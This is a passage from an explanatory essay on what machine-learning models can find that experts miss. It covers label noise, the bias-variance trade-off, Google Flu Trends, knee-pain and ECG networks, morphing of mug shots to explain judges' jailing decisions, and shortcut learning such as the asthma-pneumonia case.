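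This is good evidence that experts can miss something for decades. But the network's only inputs were the prizes and their probabilities, which economists already considered. The economists had missed ways in which those inputs combine. Once somebody describes a new pattern, people can write it into a rule, so the model's advantage may be temporary.

### Labels, bias and variance

A learner that needs no list of traces still needs good labels, and enough of them. Suppose a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random. Where the true rate of a disease is q, the labels will show a rate of

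q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, true rates of 20% and 60% appear as 26% and 58%. The order is unchanged, but the gap is smaller, so developers need more cases to detect it. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If radiologists tend to overlook faint fractures, a model fitted to their labels will classify them as healthy bone, and a test against the same radiologists' labels will count this as correct.

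The number of cases a learner needs also depends on how flexible it is. Statisticians divide learning error into squared bias and variance. When the same kind of model is fitted to many training sets, bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much its predictions differ from one training set to the next. More flexible models tend to have less bias but more variance.

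In a hypothetical example, a clinic sees equal numbers of 100 kinds of knee and wants to predict pain scores. Within each kind, the scores have a variance of 4, which no model can remove. The true averages of the 100 kinds have a variance of 0.5. The clinic could predict the overall average for everyone, which gives a squared bias of 0.5 and hardly any variance. Or it could predict a separate average for each kind, calculated from n past cases of that kind, which gives no bias but a variance of 4/n. The table shows the expected squared error on new patients.

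| Past cases of each kind | One average for everyone | A separate average for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.51 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 4.51 | 4.50 |
| 40 | 4.50 | 4.10 |

The differences between knees are real, but the clinic does better to ignore them when it has four cases of each kind and to use them when it has 40.

Dawes thought that fitted weights needed 15 or 20 past cases per indicator to beat equal weights, but the Fragile Families teams had about six indicators per case. A shortage of cases doesn't explain every disappointing result, though. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register-based model on as few people as the survey had, its score fell from 0.59 to 0.50. But increasing the number of people from about 100,000 to 4 million improved the score only marginally.

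Developers can train a model on fewer cases if they bring in knowledge from elsewhere. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024), in *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*, give the example of predicting water quality in lakes, most of which nobody monitors closely. Scientists can train a model on the well-observed lakes and then adjust it to another lake using a few measurements, or they can build in laws such as the conservation of energy. The knee researchers similarly started from networks trained on ordinary photographs. None of these approaches requires a list of indicators, but they all require information beyond the labelled cases for the task.

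### Gigerenzer's case for simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules often predict better than complex models when the future is uncertain. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, which he wrote with Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), explains this partly in terms of variance, since a rule with no adjustable numbers has nothing to overfit. People can also understand such a rule, teach it and apply it without a computer.

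Katsikopoulos and colleagues give the example of shop and airline managers who predict that past customers will buy again if they have bought something in the last nine months. In a 2008 study, this rule misclassified 23% of an airline's customers and 17% of a clothing firm's, while a statistical model fitted to the same firms' sales misclassified 27% and 25%. The two methods did equally well at an online CD shop. They also cite a review of 97 comparisons in forecasting, in which complex methods had on average 27% more error than simple ones.

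In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the econometrician Castle agrees that forecasters should always test complex models against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity itself makes a forecast accurate. The subtitle offers adaptability as another possible explanation. A rule that uses only the latest figures adjusts quickly when circumstances change, and so might a complicated model refitted every week.

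The nine-month rule also depends on managers having noticed that recent customers come back. So much of Gigerenzer's evidence comes from problems where people already have one very good indicator. The argument from unknown indicators gives no reason to expect much from a model in those problems.

### What success on new cases leaves open

A held-out test can show that a model has found something that predicts the label in cases from the same source, but not whether it is a new trace, a better use of familiar signs or an accident of data collection. Mullainathan and Rambachan similarly note that they could not tell from their network's better predictions which patterns it had picked up, so they generated specific examples and tested them on new people.

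### Chosen variables and raw inputs

Researchers can test this argument. If it is right, a flexible algorithm should gain little over a simple formula when experts have already chosen the variables, because the experts have already found many of the indicators the algorithm could find. It should gain more on raw inputs such as pixels or text, where experts may have missed many indicators.

Many medical studies test the part about chosen variables by comparing a flexible model with a logistic regression on the same patient records. A logistic regression adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 such studies. On average, machine learning had no advantage in AUC in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, but it had a higher AUC in the 137 with a high risk of bias. This suggests that some of the reported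 gains came from faulty testing.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) went back to the Fragile Families data in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* and predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 instead of six. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, including neural networks and combinations of decision trees, and compared the best one with a regression on a single variable picked by a computer. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over the single variable was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. The single variable did better for 31% of the outcomes.

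The researchers found that a regression using the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 scored 0.62 for measured height, the same as the winning model. The models' apparent gain of about 0.3 in predicting height was over a regression that used only the child's sex.

This was an imperfect test of flexible models. The analysis used only 2,121 families, and each model kept at most 50 variables, chosen automatically by how strongly each was associated with the outcome on its own. A variable that matters only in combination with another could easily have been dropped before the flexible model could use it.

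Laboratory experiments in economics give a cleaner comparison, because they can have many observations and few inputs. Liang describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

If a naive guess has an error of 10, an economic model 4 and the best possible rule 3, the model's completeness is 6/7, or 86%. Researchers often use a flexible algorithm's error to estimate the best possible rule's error. Liang reports that, by this measure, economic models are nearly complete for several tasks, such as predicting how people value simple lotteries and how often they cooperate in a repeated game. Mullainathan and Rambachan's network is a partial exception, because it beat the known theories using only prizes and probabilities. Experts' choice of variables therefore doesn't guarantee that their formula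 is good enough, especially when there are thousands of varied cases to learn from.

The evidence on raw inputs is more mixed. Networks given the pixels of knee X-rays graded them better than programs that used hand-engineered features. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 matched or beat two established ways of predicting those people's cognition and education. The study does not establish which features of the essays were responsible.

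The Dutch registers are a harder case. They are closer to raw data than a survey is, because officials collected them for administration, not to test theories about families. The best register-based model scored 0.59, compared with 0.19 for a logistic regression on a few basic facts such as age, partnership and existing children. That is a large gain, but the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage. The regression predicted a birth only when it estimated the chance at 50% or more, a poor threshold for an event that happens to 15% of people. Several teams had tuned their thresholds to maximise the score. Two models designed to process each person's life as a sequence of events, one of them a language model, scored 0.57, no better than the winner, which was a conventional combination of decision trees.

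So the prediction holds up fairly well for variables that experts have chosen. Flexible models sometimes gain a great deal on raw inputs, but collections of images and text also tend to be much larger than surveys, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the extra cases. Beating a simple formula over individual pixels also proves little. The harder test is whether a flexible model beats a formula over signs that experts have measured carefully.

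### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a public test of the argument, with perhaps the longest list of candidate indicators anyone had tried. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, but at the time it published them with a delay of one to two weeks. In 2008 Google began estimating the same figure from people's searches, with a delay of about a day.

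Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States and made no assumptions about which of them had to do with flu. They calculated each search's weekly share of all searches in each of nine regions and measured how well that share alone could predict the CDC's figure in weeks they had held back. To do this, they fitted 450 million models. They ranked the searches by their average performance across the regions, tried adding together different numbers of the top searches, and found that the top 45 worked best. If Q is the combined share of these 45 searches, the final model was a straight line relating their log-odds, ln(Q/(1 − Q)), to the log-odds of a visit for flu-like illness. On 42 later weeks that the engineers had not used before, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

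That final line was about as simple as a model can be, so the danger of overfitting came from the search for indicators. Even if only one in a million unrelated searches happened to track the flu figures, the candidates would include 50 of them, enough to fill the list. Requiring a good match in all nine regions made coincidences less likely, but it gave little protection against searches that rise every winter. "High school basketball" was among the top 100 because the basketball season overlaps with the flu season. It did not make the final 45, which all looked related to flu. However, people can also search for coughs and remedies in winter without having flu.

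The engineers had also fitted the model only to weeks within the normal flu season, because the CDC supplied no figures for the rest of the year. In 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, spread outside the normal season, and the model greatly underestimated it. Google refitted the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States...*). The new version, which used about 160 searches, overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, at one point by more than double.

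News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. Google had also changed its search engine, which by 2012 was suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Either change could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Google updated the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared all of Google's published estimates, from March 2007 to August 2015, with a rule that uses no search data and predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. But this comparison gave the rule the CDC's final figure for last week, which nobody had at the time because the CDC often revises its figures. With the figures the CDC first released, the rule's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42.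 A regression on last week's figure did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24.

The rule is always a week behind, so if flu visits jump from 2% to 4%, it will still predict 2%. It also depends entirely on the CDC's reports, which Google had intended its estimates to supplement, not to replace. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, therefore combined the two sources, fitting a model to the last three weeks of CDC figures and to Google's estimates, including the one for the current week. This cut Google's squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were badly wrong. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first release for the same week, and were available sooner.

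*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* likewise found that adding Google's estimates to past flu figures reduced the average error on new weeks by 16% to 53%, depending on how many weeks of data the model was fitted to. So the searches contained information about flu that the official figures lacked. Google's mistake was to use the searches alone, without correcting them with the official figures, a well-known indicator available every Friday.

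## Cases where a model found what experts had missed

Google's engineers could read the list of 45 searches that their flu model relied on, but a neural network that takes in an X-ray, a photograph or a heart trace provides no such list. If it predicts better than the known signs do, researchers still have to work out whether it has found a new indicator, and what that indicator is. Studies of knee pain, judges' jailing decisions and sudden cardiac death differ in how much of this they worked out.

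### Knee pain

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, and most of the difference remains when researchers compare patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress or social isolation. Or the knees themselves may differ in ways the grade doesn't measure, which is plausible because its inventors developed it on white British patients. The right treatment depends on the cause, since surgery and physiotherapy can't do much about stress.

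American researchers tested this in 2021 with data on 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The patients had X-rays at up to five visits over four years and answered a questionnaire about each knee, which scored pain from 0 (the worst) to 100 (none). Each knee at each visit counted as a separate case, for a total of 36,369. Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of the other patients, nearly all of whom were white.

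The researchers trained a convolutional network on 2,877 of the patients to predict the pain score from the image. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other signs, such as bone spurs, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. They never gave it those readings as inputs. They set aside the other 1,295 patients and did not analyse their data until the model was final.

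On those patients, the model's R² for pain was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the grade. Both figures are low, but the model did much better at accounting for the racial gap. To measure this, the researchers fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The number b is then the gap between Black patients and others whose knees are equally severe by the chosen measure. With no measure of severity in the equation, the gap was 10.6 points. With the radiologists' grade it was 9.7, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the gap. With the model's prediction it was 6.1, so the model accounted for 43%. The model also accounted for more of the gap between poorer and richer patients (32% against 16%) and between those without and with a college degree (30% against 8%).

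Much of the study tests whether this result has a simpler explanation. The model's output can take any value while the grade has only five levels, and the finer scale alone might have given the model its advantage, so the researchers divided the output into five groups of the same sizes as the grades. The R² fell only to 0.15, and the two measures put just 49% of knees at the same level. The model was therefore ranking knees differently from the grade, not just more finely.

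The model might still have been reweighting signs that radiologists already record. To check, the researchers added the grade and the 18 other signs to a regression of pain on the model's prediction. The coefficient on the prediction barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.95. Together, the known signs explained 73% of the variation in the model's predictions, but the remaining variation also predicted pain.

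This comes close to the harder test of comparing a model with all the known signs measured separately, but radiologists had recorded most of the 18 signs only for patients who at some point had clear osteoarthritis in at least one knee. For everyone else the researchers entered zeros, which assumes that the signs were absent. If a patient in that group had a faint bone spur, the model could have detected it and been credited with finding something new. A comparison with MRI scans provides some reassurance. For the 22% of cases with scans, the model's R² was 0.20, compared with 0.14 for a summary of the damage specialists had seen in the cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow.

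The model might also have used artefacts, since networks can predict from the same X-rays whether patients drink beer or eat refried beans. When the researchers covered small regions of each image in turn, covering the joint itself changed the prediction most. They also retrained the model five times, each time leaving out one of the five clinics that had recruited patients. On the clinics left out, its R² averaged 0.13, lower than before but still above the grade's 0.10.

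Finally, the model could have narrowed the racial gap partly by recognising race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients, but it must have done more than that, because it beat the grade within each racial group. The researchers also trained a network on no Black patients, so it could hardly have learned a link between race and pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on racially mixed sets of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute this improvement to the diversity of the training data, presumably because some painful defects are more common in Black patients. That is plausible, but some of the improvement could come from recognising race itself, and this experiment can't separate the two.

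The researchers said they could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) cites the study as evidence of physical defects in the knee that medicine does not yet understand. This claim goes a little too far, given the zeros in the data and the lack of a test on a separate collection of patients, which the researchers had called for.

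An earlier study of a different American cohort is a reason to want that test. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, experts' readings of X-rays identified people with consistent knee pain best, and features that a program computed from the images came close. The study used a different method and definition of pain, so it doesn't contradict the later result. But it shows that a computer doesn't always find more in a knee X-ray than a radiologist does.

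Not knowing the features also makes it harder to decide whether to operate. In a simulation they called speculative, the researchers made a knee eligible for replacement if it was both very painful and severely arthritic. When they measured severity with the model instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. But replacing a joint relieves pain by removing damaged tissue, and a surgeon who has only a high score doesn't know what the damage is or whether the operation would remove it.

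### Mug shots and jailing decisions

The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to name what a network had found. They studied the hearing, usually held within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, at which a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. Judges must by law base this decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. To find out what else influences judges, they used data on arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. For each case they had the defendant's age, sex, charge, criminal record and the mug shot that the sheriff's office posts online. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants.

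The model was trained to predict the judge's decision, so a high score means that judges tend to jail people who look like the defendant, not that the defendant is dangerous. Ludwig and Mullainathan explicitly distance their work from phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the head.

They trained one model on the written records and a convolutional network on the mug shots alone, using 22,696 cases, and tested both on 9,604 others. The two models combined had an AUC of 0.780, and the mug-shot network alone had 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the mug-shot network alone achieved (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.780 − 0.5), or 45%, of the combined models' improvement over guessing. Measured by R², its share was 0.03 of 0.11, or 27%. These two shares are the basis for saying that the face explains between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

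Those shares are of the predictable variation, and the face explained only about 3% of all the variation. The shares also count information already in the file, such as the defendant's sex, so they overstate what the photograph adds. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face scores at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the quarter with the lowest. The jailing rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 5 points.

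Perhaps judges use the face as a clue to risk. Among released defendants, those with higher face scores were more likely to be arrested again. To test whether this was enough to justify the judges' behaviour, Ludwig and Mullainathan compared two slopes. The chance of jail rose by 0.61 for each unit of predicted rearrest risk, and by 0.70 for each unit of face score. If judges reacted to faces only because of risk, each unit of face score would have to correspond to 0.70/0.61, or 1.14, units of rearrest risk. It actually corresponded to 0.61 units. The calculation is rough, because police may react to faces too and nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The economists tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake.

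They then checked whether known biases could explain the network's predictions. Online workers rated the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to snap judgments: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other workers looked at pairs of defendants and guessed which one the judge had jailed, and were paid a small amount for each correct answer. Their guesses were meant to capture anything that people can sense in a face but can't put into words, the kind of knowledge that interested Polanyi. They guessed correctly 51.4% of the time.

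All these ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for them reduced the slope on the face score from 0.70 to 0.62, so the network had mostly found something else.

### How a model's indicator gets a name

The usual way to inspect an image network is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect its output. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that predicts age, and the map highlighted almost the whole face. Even a sharper map would show only which areas affect the score. If it highlighted the chin, for example, nobody could tell whether a longer beard raised or lowered the score. Comparing real photographs with high and low scores doesn't work well either, because any two faces differ in many ways unrelated to the score.

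They solved this by making pairs of artificial faces that differ in little except the score. This requires a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture G(z). During training, the generator produces fake mug shots while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. After training, almost any list produces a realistic face, and similar lists produce similar faces.

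The computer picks a random starting list and then changes it in many small steps:

new z = old z + small step × (the direction in which m(G(z)) rises fastest)

Here m is the network that predicts jailing. The result is a morph, a face that gradually changes into one with a higher score. In one example, the predicted chance of jail rose from 13% to 41%. The generator is needed because changing the pixels directly also raises the score but soon produces something that doesn't look like a face.

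Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people describe the morphs, to avoid reading their own ideas into them. They recruited 54 people online and showed each of them 50 pairs. For each pair, participants picked the face they thought had the higher score and then learned the answer. They began at little better than chance but were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. They then wrote down what differed between the faces. Three assistants who did not know the findings sorted the comments into categories and found that nearly 40% of the participants had mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

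At this stage, "well-groomed" was only a guess about what the network used. To test it, the economists had 343 other people rate the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Individual ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14, so the economists averaged about 11 ratings for each photograph in the test set. The network gave better-groomed defendants lower scores, as the participants' comments implied. Judges also jailed them less often, by 2 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in grooming.

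The method can be repeated to find more features if the network is prevented from using those already found. Ludwig and Mullainathan matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating, so that grooming could not help predict the outcome, and trained a new network on these pairs. They used it to morph new faces, which they showed to 52 more people. About 22% of the comments were about how heavy or full the face was. Judges were less likely to jail people with fuller faces, by 2.8 percentage points for each standard deviation.

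Two further checks make the method more convincing. When the economists ran it on a network that predicts age, where they knew the right answer, participants picked the older face 98% of the time, and more than 80% of their comments were about age or hair colour. The economists also set aside 19,009 cases, some from a later period, and did not use them until a journal had accepted the paper. The main findings were similar in those cases.

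To find out whether people who work in the courts had already noticed these features, they also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Apart from race, nobody mentioned the defendant's appearance. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a full face.

The staff, however, were about as good as the network at predicting decisions from faces. On 360 predictions, the staff's guesses had an R² of 0.0165 and the network's 0.0166. Combining the two gave an R² of 0.0338, about double, which suggests that the staff and the network relied on different information. So a model can find an indicator that experts have missed without predicting any better than they do.

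### Sudden cardiac death

A team led by Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, has since used morphing on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors have studied for more than a century. The team published the study in June 2026, and Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* (2026) describes it.

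Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the abnormal heart rhythms that cause it. Doctors decide who should have one mainly by using ultrasound to measure how much blood the left ventricle pumps with each beat. Obermeyer points out that many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the test, while most of the defibrillators implanted because of the test never fire.

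His team collected more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 Swedish patients and matched them to national death certificates. They trained a standard type of network to predict sudden cardiac death from a ten-second recording. The network flagged about 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and 7% of them died of sudden cardiac death each year, compared with 4.6% of patients flagged by the ultrasound test. More than 86% of the patients the network flagged were not flagged by the ultrasound test. The network also worked on separate data from the United States and Taiwan, so its predictions probably didn't depend on a quirk of Swedish patients or machines. This is a much stronger external test than either the knee network or the mug-shot network has had.

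In 10,000 such patients, the network would flag about 220, of whom about 15 would die suddenly within a year and 205 would not. We can't tell from the 7% figure what share of all sudden deaths occur among the flagged patients. The figure also depends on the threshold, because a stricter one would normally flag fewer patients, with a higher death rate among them. The comparison with 4.6% therefore partly reflects the choice of threshold.

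To find out what the network used, the team built a generative model that altered a low-risk patient's real ECG step by step until the network rated it high-risk. Many of the changes involved features cardiologists already knew, but one, a subtle slurring of the wave in lead aVL, did not appear anywhere in the medical literature. A lead is one of the electrical views of the heart that an ECG records. The slurring suggests that the electrical signal breaks up as it travels through the heart muscle. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed faint, widespread scarring that could have this effect. Obermeyer describes the link to scarring as preliminary because nobody has confirmed it with tissue samples.

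Scientific American also quotes Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for preventing cardiac arrest at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and was not involved in the research. He called it important but said much more was needed before doctors could use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. Patient Care Online (2026) likewise told primary care doctors that the findings would not change their practice yet, and that the model still needed randomised trials and tests on patients followed forward in time.

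Obermeyer agrees that nobody should get a defibrillator on the network's score alone. He suggests using it to choose people for further tests, so that doctors "don't have to believe the AI at all". This is sensible, but it helps only if those tests can detect the problem. If a flagged patient's ultrasound is normal, the doctor still has to decide whether to believe the network, and Obermeyer himself says that normal ultrasounds are common among people who die suddenly.

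### What a name does not prove

The table compares how far the three studies got.

| | Knee pain | Jailing decisions | Sudden cardiac death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Pain reported by the patient | The judge's decision | Cause of death on the certificate |
| Evidence of something new | Predicted pain after controls for 19 known signs | Predicted decisions after controls for known traits and people's guesses | A feature absent from the medical literature |
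| Furthest test | Clinics left out of training, within one study | Later cases in the same county | Patients in two other countries |
| Named feature | None | Grooming, full face | Slurring in lead aVL |
| Evidence about causes | None for any particular feature | An experiment with members of the public | A preliminary link to scarring |

Mullainathan worked on all three studies and Obermeyer on both medical ones, so the table is not evidence that unconnected groups keep making such discoveries. Independent replication of the ECG study may take a while because, according to Obermeyer, data like his team's are "incredibly hard to access" (HCPLive, 2026). A second phase of the study is under way.

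Naming the two features doesn't show that they influence judges. Badly groomed defendants might be more likely to use drugs or to be poor, and judges might be reacting to that instead. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the features don't seem to be simple stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which members of the public acted as judges and saw a criminal record alongside a mug shot, randomly morphed to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants. Because the morphing was random, appearance must have caused the difference. But the participants were not judges, and a real judge also sees the defendant in court and hears from the lawyers.

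How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the name. Someone who wants to make judges fairer needs to know whether grooming itself affects their decisions, because otherwise helping defendants shave would achieve nothing. A cardiologist can use slurring as a warning sign even if scarring causes both the slurring and the deaths. But the cardiologist needs to know whether patients with the sign live longer if they get a defibrillator, and studying the waveform can't show that.

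The features that researchers can name are also rarely all that a network uses. Grooming and facial fullness, together with all the known traits, explained only 27% of the variation in the mug-shot network's predictions. Those two features alone had an R² of 0.006 for judges' decisions, compared with 0.033 for the network, so someone who learned to spot both would still predict much worse than the network does. The same may be true of someone who looked only for slurring in lead aVL, since the ECG network also relied on other features, many of them already familiar.

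The evidence for grooming also looks weaker than the evidence for facial fullness. When Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the known traits, people's guesses and the other new feature, the link between facial fullness and jailing hardly changed, but the link between grooming and jailing fell by half and was only marginally significant. Part of what participants called grooming was probably a trait psychologists had already measured, such as looking competent.

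A morph can show only what the generator can draw, so if the generator never learned to produce scars, the morphs can't reveal that scars matter. People also have to name what the morphs show, so the method can't produce a concept that nobody has yet. Ludwig and Mullainathan give gravity and probability as examples of ideas it could not have produced.

Despite these limits, naming an indicator is useful because people can then look for it without the original model. Researchers in another county can have local mug shots rated for grooming and check whether judges there react the same way. A cardiologist can look for slurring on a paper ECG. By contrast, people can apply the knee researchers' discovery only by running their network.

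Researchers could also use morphing to try to name the knee features. *Image prediction of disease progression by style-based manifold extrapolation* (2021) describes a generative model that takes a knee X-ray from the same American collection and produces a realistic picture of how the joint might look years later. A similar model could alter an X-ray until the pain network's score got worse, and radiologists could then describe what had changed.

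### Newer ways to turn predictions into hypotheses

*Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections* (Klein, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026) used heat maps rather than morphing to look for signs of type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue. Pathologists can't reliably tell from a slide whether the tissue came from someone with the disease. The study used slides from 100 living patients who had undergone pancreatic surgery, 35 of whom had diabetes. The researchers stained the slides to show different kinds of cell, trained networks on 75 of the patients and tested them on the other 25. The best network, which used stains for nerve fibres and two kinds of hormone-producing cell, had an AUC of 0.956 on the test patients.

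The networks divided each slide into small patches and gave each patch a weight, called its attention. Klein and colleagues identified the tissue in the patches with the highest weights and measured it directly. They report that people with diabetes had larger clusters of fat cells and smaller islets, the clumps of cells that make insulin and other hormones.

The direct measurements were necessary because attention alone was ambiguous. The networks gave more weight to fat cells in people without diabetes when one staining technique was used, and in people with diabetes when another was used. The researchers caution against comparing the two techniques directly, but the example shows why a map of important regions is not yet a hypothesis. The evidence is also weaker than in the mug-shot study. An AUC based on 25 people is imprecise, and the researchers calculated the attention scores from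 all 100 patients, including the 75 used for training.

Other researchers are applying the idea to text. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) reviews this work, which economists call hypothesis generation. One team used child protection investigators' case notes to generate hypotheses about what the best investigators do differently. Others have studied effective teaching, medical notes and psychology experiments. Researchers don't have to morph text, because a language model can read two sets of documents and propose differences between them in plain English. Some researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any given passage. A person or another model can then try to label each feature.

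Dell and Rambachan argue that the source of a hypothesis doesn't matter as long as researchers test it on data that played no part in producing it. An expert's hunch and a language model's suggestion would therefore face the same test. This is a good standard, but it is harder to apply when hypotheses are easy to generate, because some will pass by luck, like the mutual funds in Domingos's example. Suppose a program proposes 200 differences between good and bad investigators, none of them real. If each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, about ten will pass even on fresh data. The researchers would need a stricter threshold for each hypothesis, or another unused set of cases to retest the ten.

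## Telling a real indicator from an artefact

A pattern that holds up on fresh data is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it can still be an artefact. Suppose a hospital uses one X-ray machine for its sickest patients. The contrast of that machine's images will predict illness in every new batch from the hospital, although the machine produces that contrast whatever the state of a patient's lungs. Researchers therefore need to know why an indicator predicts the outcome, and there are five main possibilities.

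| Why the indicator predicts the outcome | Example | Should it work at another hospital? | Could changing it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the outcome | Joint damage that makes a knee hurt | Usually | Yes, if doctors can treat it |
| The outcome causes it | A limp | Usually | Rarely, though it can reveal the problem |
| Something else causes both | Tobacco-stained fingers, as a sign of lung cancer | Yes, if the same cause is at work there | No, but changing the shared cause might |
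| It is a trace of how staff cared for patients | A chest tube in someone with a collapsed lung | Only where staff give similar care | No, and withdrawing the care could do harm |
| It is a trace of how people collected the data | A metal marker that one hospital puts in its X-rays | No | No |

Stained fingers are still a reason to order a lung scan, even though washing them doesn't prevent cancer. One feature can also belong in several rows. Excess weight may cause knee pain by loading the joint, and knee pain may cause weight gain by keeping people from exercising.

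A shortcut is an indicator that predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the intended task. Shortcut learning occurs when training produces a model that relies on one. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) add in *ShortKit-ML* that shortcuts become unreliable when the data change. That is true of the metal marker, but an indicator that reflects the care patients received can keep predicting well across hospitals, because many hospitals treat the same kinds of patients in the same way. Such an indicator can still lead to dangerous decisions.

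### Asthma patients with pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

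Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Another program in the project produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors thought that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get to hospital faster.

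The label recorded whether patients died under the care they received, but the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. In a hypothetical example, 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that estimates their risk at 8% is perfectly calibrated on past records. But if a hospital treats 8% as low and sends 100 of these patients home, about 17 more will die than with intensive care. Testing the model on held-out patients, or at another hospital that treats asthma the same way, can't reveal the problem because those patients received intensive care too.

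The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have tried to fix it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but a network might have partly recovered it from wheezing, another input. They mainly worried that there might be similar patterns they didn't know about. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

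Caruana's team later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that is flexible but still readable:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve for one of 46 inputs, and each g is a coloured grid for one of ten pairs of inputs, so a doctor can look at every part of the model. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It again rated asthma patients as lower risk, as well as patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had not had a common blood test for kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

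This is a strong argument for readable models when people have chosen the inputs. It is harder to apply to X-rays, because a doctor would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel.

### Hospital and scanner cues in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that a neural network can use traces of how its data were collected. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

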